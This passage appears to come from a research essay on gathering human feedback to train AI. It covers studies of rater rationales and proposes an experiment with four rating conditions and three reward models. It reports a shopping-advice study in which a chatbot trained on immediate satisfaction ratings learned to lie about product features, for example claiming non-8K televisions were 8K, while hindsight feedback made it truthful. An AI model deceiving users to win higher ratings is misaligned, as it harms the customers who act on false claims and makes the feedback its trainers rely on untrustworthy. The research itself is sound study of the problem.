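The simulation depends on what the user bought but not on how the chatbot described it, so exaggerating a television's qualities can't make the simulated television better.

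In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer choosing between three products whose full specifications only the chatbot could see. The customer's benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 got a benefit of 0.8. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, the rater and the simulator.

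When the rater gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's benefit fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions were 8K. When the rater saw the outcome first, satisfaction and benefit rose together. In the same case, the chatbot then admitted that none of the televisions was 8K. The researchers found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In a separate study with human users, the chatbot trained with hindsight gave people better outcomes and left them more satisfied.

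Raters with hindsight can still rely on easily stated reasons, because the outcome makes a predictive feature easy to state. For example, "the television turned out not to be 8K" is as easy to say as "it says the television is 8K", so raters need no special insight to use the predictive feature.

Showing raters simulated outcomes works less well when nobody knows the true outcome. The shopping experiment had a table of true specifications to draw on. Without such a record, if a model wrongly treats a dosage as safe and a similar model simulates the patient, the simulated patient may recover. The simulator isn't rewarded for making the answer look good, but it can share the same mistake. When outcomes are real but uncertain, raters who see only one may reward some bad advice that happened to work, though this luck should mostly average out over thousands of comparisons.

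### The missing experiment

None of these trials had the same raters judge answers with and without a request for reasons, then checked their choices against the truth. Wojtowicz and colleagues came closest by randomly assigning some people only to choose, but different people corrected the inferred reasons, and there is no right answer when choosing a film. Peng and colleagues had a correct standard, but they told participants what it was.

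Researchers have also asked for reasons when collecting other kinds of labels. *Mix and Match* (2018), a paper about evaluating search engines, cites work by McDonnell and colleagues on collecting rationales when people judge whether a document is relevant to a search. The title of their 2017 paper refers to the "many benefits" of doing so. But relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so these judgements are easier to compare with an expert's view than with a fact. *Cicero*, a 2018 system, has crowdworkers argue with each other to make their labels more accurate, so they both give reasons and hear someone else's.

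*Closing the Loop* (2023) had some annotators look for sponsored posts on social media both with and without explanations, but ChatGPT wrote the explanations. With explanations, annotators' accuracy on posts that disclosed their sponsorship improved by about 3%, and the share of all posts they labelled as sponsored rose by about 9%. The explanations may therefore have made annotators both better at noticing disclosures and readier to call a post sponsored.

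A direct test would use pairs of answers to questions with known answers, one right and one wrong. The researchers would add citations and tidy formatting to the right answer in some pairs and to the wrong one in others, chosen at random. Every rater would work under four conditions:

- choosing without giving a reason
- writing a reason and then choosing
- choosing and then writing a reason
- writing about something unrelated and then choosing, to allow for the time and effort of writing

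Raters should earn the same bonus for accuracy throughout. Half of them should start by choosing without giving reasons, since people used to explaining their choices may keep thinking up reasons when nobody asks. The researchers would measure accuracy and estimate how much weight raters gave to citations and to correctness in each condition.

A fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%, about the size of the gap in the basketball study, would take roughly 1,400 choices per condition to detect reliably. A three-point fall would take about 3,800. These figures assume independent choices, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance level. Both sample sizes are small by the standards of preference datasets.

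The researchers could then train three reward models and test them on new questions with known answers. The first would learn from choices raters made without giving reasons, the second from choices raters made after writing reasons, and the third from those same choices together with the written reasons. Comparing the first two models would show how asking for reasons affected the choices, and comparing the last two would show how useful the reasons were as training data. If writing reasons first made the choices worse but the reasons were useful for training, a developer could collect choices from one group of raters and reasons from another.
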